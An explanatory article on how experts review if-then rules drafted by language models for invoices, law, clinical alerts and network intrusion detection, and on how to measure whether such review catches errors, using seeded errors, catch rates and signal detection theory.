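# Expert review of rules proposed by language models: when it catches errors and when it does not

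## What does it mean for an expert to review a rule proposed by a model?

In decision software, a rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then draw this conclusion or take this action". Organisations apply such rules to many cases, including web requests, benefit claims, patients' records and invoices. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft these rules from a law, a medical guideline or the description of a security flaw. An expert in the field then reviews the draft and decides whether it takes effect. Often nobody else looks at the rule before it is used.

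An accounts department might use this rule to guard against sham suppliers: *if the supplier was added in the last 30 days and the invoice exceeds 5,000, hold it for checking*. The rule has two conditions, joined by "and", and one action. In machine learning, the conditions are called the body or antecedent, and the conclusion, here the action, is called the head or consequent (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018, *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*).

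Any part of the rule can be wrong. The limit may be too low, or the rule may use "and" where it should use "or". It may lack an exception, such as one for the electricity company that the firm has just switched to. The wording may also leave unclear whether the 30 days run from the day a clerk entered the supplier in the register or from the first order, and whether the 5,000 is before or after tax. A reviewer who approves the rule also answers these questions, knowingly or not.

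### Where models draft rules

*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's cloud division uses a model to write detection rules for newly published software flaws. Each rule is a pattern that picks out web requests trying to exploit one flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database published more than 48,000 new flaws in 2025. That year there were more than 15 high-severity flaws for every rule that an internal team could have written by hand.

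Governments have a longer-standing project, Rules as Code, which turns legislation into programs. New Zealand and Denmark both started in 2018, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and most of the work is still being piloted and covers benefit eligibility and tax. The experiments in the Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* had language models draft eligibility rules for food aid and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. One hope was that staff could review logic and code instead of programming.

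In medicine, rules produce the alerts and recommendations that clinicians see on screen. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn British cancer guidelines into rules such as "if the patient has obstructive jaundice, offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan". Data quality work and content moderation use rules of the same form. A data quality rule might flag any order whose delivery date is before its order date, and a moderation rule might send a post to a moderator if a day-old account has posted the same link fifty times.

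### From source to use

Every rule starts from source material, which for the invoice rule might be a file of past frauds in which the supplier was new and the sum large. The type of source determines what the reviewer should count as correct. A rule that encodes a guideline is correct if it recommends what the guideline recommends, even where the guideline itself is mistaken. A detection rule has to catch attacks and leave ordinary users alone, however closely it follows the report of the flaw. The information a reviewer needs is also more scattered in some sources than in others. Bae (2026) explains in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise depends on at least five provisions in four layers of law, and some of the decisive ones are outside the main text of the statute.

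The model then writes a draft, either all at once or in steps. Gupta and colleagues had the model list the medical terms in the guideline, then the relations between them, and then the rules, so that a person could inspect each intermediate result. Amazon's system writes five candidate rules at once for each flaw and tries up to five times to improve each one.

Automated checks come next. The most basic one tests whether the rule runs. In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025), a compiler tests each draft, and the model uses any error messages to guide repairs. Amazon's checks are more demanding. A candidate rule must correctly classify at least eight of ten invented requests, of which seven are malicious and three harmless. A language model then scores the rule for likely faults. If the rule does not look inside the body of a request,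 the system also searches recorded traffic and passes the rule only if it matches between 10 and 500 internet addresses, more than 70% of which have a record of malicious activity. An accounts department could run a simpler check by applying the invoice rule to last year's invoices and looking at which ones it would have held.

The expert reviews the rules that survive. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *What Should an LLM Know?*, asked specialists to judge a model's claims about how to configure software, using four verdicts: valid, modify, invalid and unsure. A reviewer of the invoice rule might likewise approve it, raise the limit to 10,000, reject it because the firm's real losses come from old suppliers whose bank details a fraudster has changed, or be unsure. In that experiment, only claims that a specialist had accepted or reworded went into use, so a verdict of "unsure" kept a claim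 out. If a form offered only "approve" and "reject", an unsure reviewer would have to pick one, and nobody could later tell that choice from a firm opinion.

Reviewers also work from different evidence. The clinicians who worked with Gupta and colleagues saw the original guideline sentence, the rule in logical notation and a plain-English version of the rule. Three of them independently judged each rule by comparing it with the guideline sentence. Amazon's security engineers receive each rule as a separate item in the company's code review system. They assess whether it is technically correct, whether it could cause false alarms and whether it fits what they know about current threats, which requires them to predict how the rule will behave on future traffic.

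After approval, the software applies the rule to each new case that meets its conditions. Amazon uses the engineers' comments in the drafting stage, so a rejection can improve later drafts.

### One approval, thousands of cases

Much of what researchers know about experts and automated advice concerns single decisions, such as those about one patient, scan or invoice. Reviewing a rule is a different job, as a monitoring program from the Covid-19 pandemic shows. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the program, which sorted infected patients by risk using 41 rules that senior clinicians wrote by hand. Patients sent in their symptoms and measurements several times a day, the program assigned each report a risk level, and nurses confirmed or overrode it. The records of 109 patients yielded 3,277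 such assessments. A wrong temperature limit in the rules would have affected every report that met it, whereas a nurse who misjudged a report got only that assessment wrong.

The error also repeats in the same direction. Clerks who occasionally misjudge invoices err in both directions, so some of their errors cancel out in the totals. But if the model had written 500 instead of 5,000, the payment system would hold nearly every invoice from every new supplier, delaying payment to all of them.

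However, a rule gives the reviewer opportunities that a single decision does not. It is short and explicit, so a second person can read it and argue with it. The reviewer can test it on past cases before it is applied to new ones. The organisation can also withdraw the rule, which immediately stops it from causing more harm but does not help a family that a wrong eligibility rule has already denied food aid.

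These advantages are uneven. Angry suppliers will call if the invoice rule holds too many invoices, but nothing prompts anyone to look at the rule again if it holds too few because fraudsters have learned to send two invoices of 4,900. Tests on past cases can reveal this gap only if someone later identified the bad invoices that went through.

A rule can also become wrong after an expert has correctly approved it. When South Korea changed its definition of a small or medium enterprise in 2015, a transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A rule without that provision misclassifies these firms for three years, and a reviewer who read only the main text of the statute would have no reason to notice that it was missing. A rule that includes the provision but omits the end date starts to misclassify some of the firms on 1 April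 2018. Bae tested a hand-written version of the rule against the status that listed companies had disclosed, and adding the provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

### Counting cases, naming errors

Three quantities describe how a rule performed on past cases. Suppose the firm has 20,000 old invoices, and 400 of them came from a supplier less than 30 days old and exceeded 5,000. The rule's *coverage* is 400, the number of past cases that meet its conditions. Suppose further that 60 of the 400 proved to be false or faulty, so that a hold would have been justified. That is the rule's *support*, the number of matching cases for which the conclusion was also true. *Rule confidence* is the share of matching cases for which the rule was right:

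rule confidence = support ÷ coverage = 60 ÷ 400 = 15%

Kliegr and colleagues note that some authors express support as a share of all cases, which would make it 0.3% in this example, and that rule confidence is also called precision.

Whether 15% is good depends on what happens to the invoices the rule flags. If the department only checks them briefly, 15% may be excellent, since it finds a bad invoice for every six or seven it looks at, but the same figure would be indefensible if the rule refused payment outright. The figure also doesn't measure how many bad invoices the rule let through, and reviewers can trust a high figure too much when it is based on a handful of cases.

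*Stated confidence* is the probability or score that a model gives for its own output being right. A model might attach "90% sure" to the invoice rule even though the rule confidence, which comes from a count of invoices, is 15%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the 90% may be a rating of whether the rule is a sensible one to have, which need not be based on a count.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong automated advice, such as approving a faulty rule because a model proposed it. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, automated checks may find no problem with a rule, so the reviewer does not look for a missing exception.

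A study of single decisions suggests how often professionals may fail to catch bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used a language model in 2024. Physicians who later reviewed 1,469 records judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. These figures are consistent with errors of commission, but the records cannot show whether clinicians considered the advice and agreed with it or never considered it.

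### From author to reviewer

Rules used to come from experts. From the 1970s, engineers interviewed specialists at length to build expert systems, programs that reasoned with the specialists' knowledge in if-then form. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, describe two such systems from around 1980. One advised engineers on how to analyse structures such as aircraft wings, and each of its first 170 rules took about four hours to formulate and implement. The other dealt with bleeding disorders, had a medical student as its expert, and took about an hour per rule. They call the extraction of knowledge from experts a "crucial bottleneck". Srinivasan and Menzies report that builders in the 1980s expected only five to ten rules per expert per day, which roughly fits the faster of the two projects. The process was slow, but it meant that the expert knew why each condition was in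 the rule.

In the 1990s researchers began deriving rules from records instead. Rule mining programs search a database for things that occur together, such as shoppers who buy onions and potatoes also buying hamburger meat, and list the rules whose support and rule confidence pass limits set by an analyst. The expert now had to judge rules that came without a colleague's reasoning. Hospitals have used this approach to reduce their alerts. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* reports that changes found by a program and validated by experts could have eliminated 9.3% of alert firings. From about 2023 researchers also used language models to draft rules or changes to them. In an early trial, *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, five clinicians rated suggestions for improving seven alerts, 36 from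 ChatGPT and 29 from people. Nine of the 20 best-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT. In *Large language models for generating rules, yay or nay?*, Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues (2024) proposed having a model draft pandemic triage rules and clinicians review them before deployment. Unlike a rule mining program, a language model can produce a rule without a database of cases, and it can give a fluent reason for the rule just as easily when the rule is bad.

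### What an approval is worth

An expert's approval is evidence that a rule is right only if the expert approves right rules at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 draft rules are right. A reviewer who approves 90% of the right rules and 90% of the wrong ones passes 90 rules, of which 72, or 80%, are right, the same share as with no review. A reviewer who approves 76 of the right rules and 5 of the wrong ones passes 81, of which 94% are right. A manager who looked only at the number of approvals could hardly tell the two reviewers apart, because both approve most of the rules they see.

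The specialists whom Srinivasan and Menzies recruited judged 61 claims. They accepted 47, modified 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5. Srinivasan and Menzies take this as a sign that the specialists actively filtered the model's beliefs, and the written objections show that they read some claims closely. But nobody had established beforehand which claims were false, so we can't tell from the tally how many false ones got through. Two specialists also disagreed about the claim that more changes to a project's requirements would raise its cost and leave teams idle. One accepted it unchanged, and the other objected that it did not apply to small changes.

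Few studies have directly measured expert review of model-written rules. Most of the evidence comes from experts who reviewed other kinds of model output. These experts usually saw only one case and had no archive to test the output against.

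## How can one tell whether review is catching errors?

Suppose a model proposes 100 rules and 20 of them are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 15 of the wrong rules and 3 of the sound ones. Reviewer B doesn't read the rules and rejects 18 at random. Both approve 82 rules, so their approval rates are identical. But only 5 of the rules A approves are wrong, about 6%, whereas B approves about 16 wrong rules on average, or 20%.

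Two other rates distinguish A from B. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong rules that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and A's is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of sound rules that the reviewer rejects, and A's is 3 out of 80, or just under 4%. Both of B's rates are 18%. B rejects nearly one rule in five but is still *rubber-stamping*, which means that B's approval hardly depends on whether the rule is right.

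### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates how well people tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check a model's work. In this theory, each rule arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong rules arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some sound rules look odd and some wrong ones look fine. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

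d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For A this gives 0.67 − (−1.78), or about 2.5. B's two rates are equal, so B's d′ is 0. A reviewer who catches every error in a short test would get an infinite d′. To avoid this, Peh and colleagues add half an item to each count and one to each total, which would lower A's figure slightly, to about 2.35.

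If a manager tells both reviewers to be stricter, A rejects rules on weaker suspicion, but A's ability to tell wrong rules from sound ones stays the same. B rejects 50 rules at random instead of 18.

| Reviewer | Wrong rules rejected (of 20) | Sound rules rejected (of 80) | Wrong share of approved rules | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 6% | 2.5 |
| A, stricter | 18 | about 10 | 3% | 2.5 |
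| B (average) | 3.6 | 14.4 | 20% | 0 |
| B, stricter (average) | 10 | 40 | 20% | 0 |

B's catch rate has nearly tripled, but the approved rules are no better than before. A warning or a training course that raises the catch rate may likewise leave the approved rules no better, which is why Peh and colleagues object to tests that score only the errors caught. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that when one language model oversees another, a longer record of the steps taken may make the overseer reject more work, including correct work, without making it better at finding flaws.

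Whether A should be stricter depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If approving a wrong rule is as bad as rejecting a sound one, A did better before, with 8 mistakes instead of 12. If approving a wrong rule is twenty times as bad, the old threshold leads to 103 units of harm and the new one to about 50, counting each rejection of a sound rule as one unit. The reviewer should reject a rule when the odds that it is wrong exceed the harm of rejecting a sound rule divided by the harm of approving a wrong one. When the second harm is twenty times the first, that means rejecting any rule with more than about a 5% chance of being wrong. This might suit a rule that denies people food aid, but it would be too strict for one that only triggers a brief look at an invoice.

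A low d′ may be due to missing information rather than a mistake by the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the signs of a problem are available to the overseer from whether the overseer notices them. For instance, a reviewer who has only the main text of the Korean statute doesn't have access to the signs.

### Planting known errors

To calculate either rate, someone has to know which rules are wrong, and in ordinary work nobody does. One solution is the *seeded error*, an item known to be wrong that the organisation places among those under review.

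Airport security routinely uses seeded errors. At many airports, the X-ray system inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Officers press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. European Union rules require extra training for officers whose catch rate is below a minimum.

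Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry prohibited items through in their bags. Officers whose hit rate on the projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the projections, so the hit rate overstated how well they detected items carried in bags.

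One probable reason is that some projections are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 projected images and judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object in the bag, and others were where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The equivalent in rule review would be changing the 5,000 limit in the invoice rule to 5 million. Every reviewer would catch the change, and the organisation would overestimate its reviewers.

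To make a realistic planted error, one can take a rule that experts have already checked against its source, change one thing, and record what is now wrong and which passage proves it. Studies have planted similar errors in scientific papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changes a figure in one place, such as a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold, but leaves the correct figure elsewhere in the paper. It also reverses statements and leaves the passages that contradict them. In a rule, 30 days can become 60, or "and" can become "or". *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) uses 100 planted errors, some of which are deletions, including the loss of a sentence that explained how a paper had calculated its main measure. The natural thing to delete from a rule is an exception.

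The seeded errors should also match the mistakes that models make. Peh and colleagues plant omissions and unsupported additions, because other researchers have found both to be common in machine-written summaries. They insert the errors with a program after the model has replied, because the model refused all five times they told it to state a falsehood about the material. Reviewers can also be tested on errors caught in earlier drafts, but using only those would leave out the kinds of error that reviewers miss. Rules that the organisation had to withdraw after approval can supply some of these.

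A second expert should confirm that each planted error is really wrong and that a reviewer could spot it from the material provided. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted 34 false scores among a model's ratings of teaching videos, but 8 had to be discarded because experts did not agree on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge that the video did not supply. Its 12 experts caught 44% of the remaining 26 and objected to 10% of the correct scores, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the false scores that were two points off on a five-point scale and 55% of those that were four points off. An organisation can therefore raise its catch rate by planting bigger errors, and a comparison between two teams or two years means little unless the planted errors are equally hard to spot.

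The test also needs rules known to be sound, because the false rejection rate cannot be calculated without them. Buser and colleagues could not calculate this rate because officers also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized liquids, and the system recorded only the total number of bags stopped. Some of the sound rules should look suspicious. For example, an invoice rule with a correct but odd-looking exception for one electricity company would show whether a reviewer checks the exception or rejects it on sight. The software must remove all seeded rules, including those the reviewer approved, before any of them take effect.

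### How many seeds are enough?

If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 51% to 91%. The result is therefore consistent with a reviewer who misses a tenth of such errors or one who misses nearly half. If the reviewer catches 150 of 200, the interval narrows to about 68% to 81%.

A perfect score on a short test can also mislead. A reviewer who catches all 5 planted errors might still miss up to 45% of similar errors. Showing with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than one in ten requires 29 catches in a row, because someone who misses exactly one in ten would manage that just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

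Comparing individuals takes even more seeds. Buser and colleagues measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 projections per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 projections, depending on the half-year.

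These numbers are hard to reach in rule review. If a reviewer sees 20 rules a week and 3% of them are seeds, collecting 100 results takes more than three years. Most organisations would have to pool results across a team or hold a separate test with many more seeds. Reviewers in such a test know that errors are common, so they may catch a larger share than in daily work, where errors are rarer and easier to miss.

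### Right at first, wrong after advice

The catch rate doesn't show whether the model misled the reviewer, because an expert who approves a wrong rule might have made the same mistake when writing the rule alone. Researchers who study automation bias isolate the effect of advice by asking experts to judge each case twice, first alone and then with the model's advice. They count *negative consultations*, the cases in which a right judgement became wrong after wrong advice.

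In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report that pathologists switched from right to wrong after wrong advice in 7% of all judgements made with advice, and they cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%. The total includes judgements where no such switch was possible, because the advice was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. If a switch was possible in only 20 of every 100 judgements, 7 switches would mean that the experts gave in 35% of the time. A study that reports only the share of all judgements can therefore make experts seem much harder to mislead than they are. The same design also shows how many wrong judgements good advice corrected, and a fair account of the model's effect includes both these corrections and the switches to wrong answers.

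This measure is awkward to apply to rules because the reviewer must form an opinion before seeing the draft. An accounts expert could read the file of past frauds and write down which invoices to hold, and above what sum, before seeing the model's rule. That takes nearly as long as writing the rule, so it suits an experiment better than everyday review. The measure also cannot detect a missing exception that the expert overlooked both times.

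### Weaker signs

Most organisations have easier figures available, such as the time a reviewer spends on each rule. A very short time is informative, since nobody can compare a rule with five conditions against a guideline in four seconds. But a long time may mean only that the rule was confusing or that the reviewer was interrupted. Rewarding speed is worse than ignoring it because, as Peh and colleagues point out, the person who forwards a model's output unread is always the fastest.

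An edit shows that a reviewer changed a draft, but not that the reviewer found the error. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with draft replies written by a model, and 4 of the drafts contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 7 and 9 of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts without any edit, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. Yet 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. So between 4 and 8 physicians edited a faulty draft and left the error in, and anyone counting edits would have recorded them as active reviewers. Asking reviewers about quality doesn't solve the problem either, since 75% of these physicians considered the drafts safe.

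Agreement between reviewers is also ambiguous, because two people who approve everything agree perfectly. One of the videos used by Dong and colleagues put DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts, rating it independently, accepted the explanation as essentially correct. After the experts saw the model's scores, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model helped experts judge more consistently, but agreement would also rise if the experts had all moved their ratings towards the model's scores. Disagreement is more useful, because if two reviewers give opposite verdicts on whether a rule matches its guideline, at least one of them is wrong, and someone can find out which.

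Later reversals, in which an organisation withdraws or corrects an approved rule, are the best of these signs because they involve real errors. But they include only the errors that somebody noticed, so a low count may mean good review or poor monitoring. They also omit sound rules that a reviewer rejected, since those never took effect.

### What a study of review has to show

Showing that review works requires right answers that do not depend on the model or the reviewers. Dong and colleagues' main reference scores depended on both, because one researcher set them after reading the experts' ratings and the model's comments. Compared with these scores, the experts' average error fell by 0.14 points when they saw the model's output. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the researchers used only the experts' independent ratings as the reference.

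Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which advice will be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The experimenters made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of those images correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right. The experiment shows how strongly wrong advice can affect experts, but not how often they would make mistakes with a real system, which might err far less often and in different ways.

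A study also needs a comparison with no review. *For the record*, a survey of research on automated clinical notes, reports that clinicians' review reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those clinicians corrected the drafts. When reviewers reject items instead, comparing the number of errors before and after review can overstate how well they spot errors. In the opening example, 20 wrong rules take effect without review, but only about 16 do after B rejects 18 rules at random. A fairer baseline is the result of rejecting the same number of rules at random, so B's result is the baseline for a reviewer who rejects 18.

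The last requirement is to compare the expert with an inexpensive automatic check. When Peh and colleagues gave a current commercial model a draft with planted errors and the source text, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs. An expert who caught 75% of those errors would have caught nothing the model missed. How much an expert adds depends on which errors the expert and the check each catch. Suppose an automatic check catches 12 of the 20 wrong rules and reviewer A catches 15. If A's 15 include all of those 12, A adds only 3 of the 8 that the check missed, and 5 wrong rules still get through. If the two have only 7 catches in common, together they catch all 20.

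## Which mistakes in model-written rules do experts catch, and which do they miss?

Reviewers can often spot a mistake from the text of a rule alone, for instance when it names the wrong field. But a rule can also read well and be wrong, and then the reviewer has to check the source, the other rules in force or the cases the rule will apply to. Several studies record what experts objected to in model-written rules, but they report much less about what the experts overlooked.

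### Eight kinds of mistake

The table sorts mistakes roughly by how visible they are to someone who reads only the rule, with the most visible at the top.

| Mistake | Example in the invoice rule | What the reviewer needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | A bracket is missing and the rule does not run | Nothing, since the software reports it |
| Wrong value or field | The rule counts 30 days from the invoice date, not from the day a clerk added the supplier | Knowledge of the system in which the rule runs |
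| Over-broad condition | The rule holds every invoice above 5,000, whoever sent it | A picture of the ordinary cases that also match |
| Invented threshold | The limit is 5,000, but the firm's policy says 8,000 | The source of the number |
| Correlated feature in place of the real one | The rule holds invoices from free email addresses, because past fraudsters used them | An idea of why the pattern arose |
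| Lost exception | The exception for the new electricity company is missing | The full source |
| Conflict with another rule | A second rule pays all electricity bills on arrival | The other rules |
| Rule never proposed | No rule covers old suppliers whose bank details have changed | A separate list of what the rules should cover |

Rules with broken syntax should never reach an expert. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 27 models write rules for Snort, a program that watches a network and raises an alert when traffic matches a rule. Snort accepted 1,863 of the 2,871 drafts that looked like Snort rules, more than half of them only after the models had repaired them using the error messages.

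A program can also catch some wrong values by comparing them with a list of valid ones. Some of the Snort rules contained the address of a machine that was not on the network, or referred to a security flaw that none of its machines had. These errors appeared in 2.8% of rules when the models received only descriptions of the flaws, and in 12.9% when they also received sample attack code, probably in part because they copied addresses from the code.

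But a rule that runs can still be wrong. In 2024, Billi, Pisano and Sanchi, in *Fighting the Knowledge Representation Bottleneck with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to turn part of the European Union's law on arrest warrants into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Every rule passed the syntax check, and 23 of the model's 27 conditions matched those an expert had already written by hand. Two conditions were redundant, and in two places the model used a negative condition where the expert used a positive one. Billi and colleagues regard these as minor issues, but in general, swapping a condition for its negative can reverse the result, and a single "not" is easy to overlook in a page of code.

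The model made a more visible mistake when Billi and colleagues asked it to improve a condition about a country's commitment to carry out a sentence. Its new version applied only to offences named "offence1", "offence2" and "offence3", with a comment that the real ones should be filled in. No real offence would match the rule as written. The code is grammatical, so a syntax check would miss the mistake, but anyone who reads the rule will notice it.

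Numbers are harder to judge, because a temperature limit of 37.5 degrees looks as reasonable as one of 38. In an early experiment from 2024, Sivasothy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, to write rules for sorting Covid-19 patients by risk. The models received a short task description but no medical guideline, so any limits had to come from their training. When the researchers compared the drafts with the rules clinicians had written for the pandemic monitoring program, GPT-4's rules matched 7 times. The researchers also counted 16 wrong thresholds, 43 extra conditions and 18 wrong operators, which are the symbols that compare values or join conditions.

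The models also left out most of the rules. They produced about three sets of rules per attempt, whereas the clinicians' program had 41. Neither model mentioned muscle pain, diarrhoea or a runny nose, all of which the clinicians had used. The researchers found these gaps because they had a list that experts had written independently, not because a clinician noticed them while reading the drafts. Current models would very probably leave out less, but reviewers could still miss the omissions, because a draft that covers only fever and cough contains nothing to remind them of a runny nose.

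### How an exception to an exception goes wrong

Lost exceptions are hard to see for a similar reason, and they become harder when the source contains an exception to an exception. Suppose the firm's policy on new suppliers is: *a clerk must check any invoice above 5,000, unless the supplier is a utility, unless its bank details have changed.* The second "unless" cancels the first. A utility's invoice normally goes through unchecked, but a utility whose bank details have changed gets the same check as everyone else. In logical form, the firm may pay if

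A or (B and not C)

where A means that a clerk has checked the invoice, B that the supplier is a utility, and C that its bank details have changed.

A model might shorten this to "a clerk must check the invoice unless the supplier is a utility", which leaves out C. It might also write "unless the supplier is a utility or its bank details have changed", which turns C into a second reason not to check. The table shows what happens to an invoice above 5,000 from a new supplier that no clerk has checked.

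| Utility? | Bank details changed? | Policy | Draft without C | Draft with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| No | Yes | Hold | Hold | **Pay** |
| Yes | No | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Yes | Yes | Hold | **Pay** | **Pay** |

Both drafts agree with the policy whenever the bank details are unchanged. If the details have changed on only 4 of 400 invoices, each draft gives the right result at least 99% of the time. The few invoices it gets wrong are the ones a fraudster is most likely to send. A reviewer checking the draft with "or" against the policy can also miss the error, because both mention the same three things: the sum, the utility and the bank details. The reviewer can reliably catch it by taking an invoice with changed bank details and comparing the results under the policy and the draft.

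Models themselves have had trouble with such chains of exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models a set of rules and the facts of a case and asked for a decision. This tests applying rules rather than drafting them, but both tasks require the model to work out which exception overrides which. One set of 68 cases used an invented law on spacecraft crews, under which a pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless.

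In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 cases correctly. Simpson and colleagues reran the seven failed cases ten times each and got no correct answers, so the errors were not due to chance. In one case, a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence, both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the applicant in all three runs. They seem to have treated the exemption for experience as if it also depended on age. A model that made this mistake while drafting might produce a natural-sounding rule such as "pilots aged 60 or over with 1,000 flight hours are exempt".

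Several failures then disappeared within weeks. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right under the same name and with the same instructions. GPT-5.4, which had missed 2 of 58 cases about construction insurance, made no mistakes on those cases or on 16 new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the spacecraft cases fell slightly, from 62 to 60. On 20 deliberately harder insurance cases, one of four model configurations got all 20 right and the others got 18 or 19. These were the newest models in the benchmark, and stronger ones have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

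The results also call for caution because Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, whose rule engine was tested against the models. The engine scored 100% because the right answers came from the same kind of formal rules that it executes. An Aethis staff member who is not a lawyer wrote the expected answers for the insurance cases. To their credit, Simpson and colleagues published the cases and the failures that later vanished, and withdrew an earlier finding that they could not reproduce.

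Instructing a model to look harder for exceptions can lead it to find exceptions that do not apply. When Simpson and colleagues told a model to consider every exemption independently, wrong refusals on the spacecraft cases fell from 7 to 4, but the number of applicants wrongly accepted rose from 0 to 20. No expert reviewed model-written rules in this benchmark, so it shows how a nested exception can go wrong but not how often a reviewer would notice.

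### What security experts objected to

Di Filippo and colleagues asked experts to judge Snort rules. They invited 137 people and analysed the answers of ten, four of whom had a year's experience and four at least three years. The rules came from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model from early 2025. The experts saw each rule beside a description of the network, its known flaws and, for some flaws, sample attack code. They said whether the rule was correct, meaning that it could be adopted on that network, and how sure they were.

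Only 37.5% of the experts' verdicts were favourable. More than 70% of the time, the experts said they would not deploy the rule as written. They rated the effort needed to fix the rules at 4.25 out of 5 on average, and one commented that an engineer would have to research the flaw from scratch before starting the repair. Another thought that a rule needed only low to moderate effort, mostly tuning.

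The 37.5% is the favourable share of a small number of verdicts. The four most experienced experts gave 16 verdicts, or four each. If the other six also gave four each, there were 40 in all, of which 15 were favourable. The figure also depends more on the model than on the reviewers' skill, since the same ten people would have given a better model more approvals.

The comments are more informative than the percentage. Some experts found wrong values. One pointed out that "JumpServer runs on port 2222 and not 22" (a port is a numbered channel for network traffic). Another noticed that a rule's alert message described an attack on remote logins, but its conditions matched file sharing. A third objected that a rule monitored a port that carries encrypted traffic, while the old file-sharing protocol it was meant to catch uses a different port. Each expert knew a fact about networks that the rule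 got wrong, and could see the mistake without running anything.

The experts repeatedly complained about over-broad conditions. One rule searched for a short sequence of bytes without checking the protocol version, the message type or the position of the bytes. The reviewer wrote that it could "trigger in many cases of file transfers". Another expert doubted whether 100 events in 300 seconds were enough to indicate an attempt to overload a server. To make such an objection, a reviewer has to think of harmless traffic that also meets the conditions, and these experts had seen many examples in years of dealing with false alarms.

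Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that experience is critical, but the numbers support this only weakly. The four most experienced experts gave 11 negative verdicts out of 16 (69%). If there were 40 verdicts in total, the other six gave 14 out of 24 (58%), and a gap of that size could easily be chance. The comments are better evidence. An expert with over ten years' experience listed the checks that a rule lacked, and another named the setting it needed to count events properly, while less experienced reviewers tended to write that a rule was too general. However, the reviewer who spotted the wrong port for JumpServer had only a year's experience, and may have needed to know only that program.

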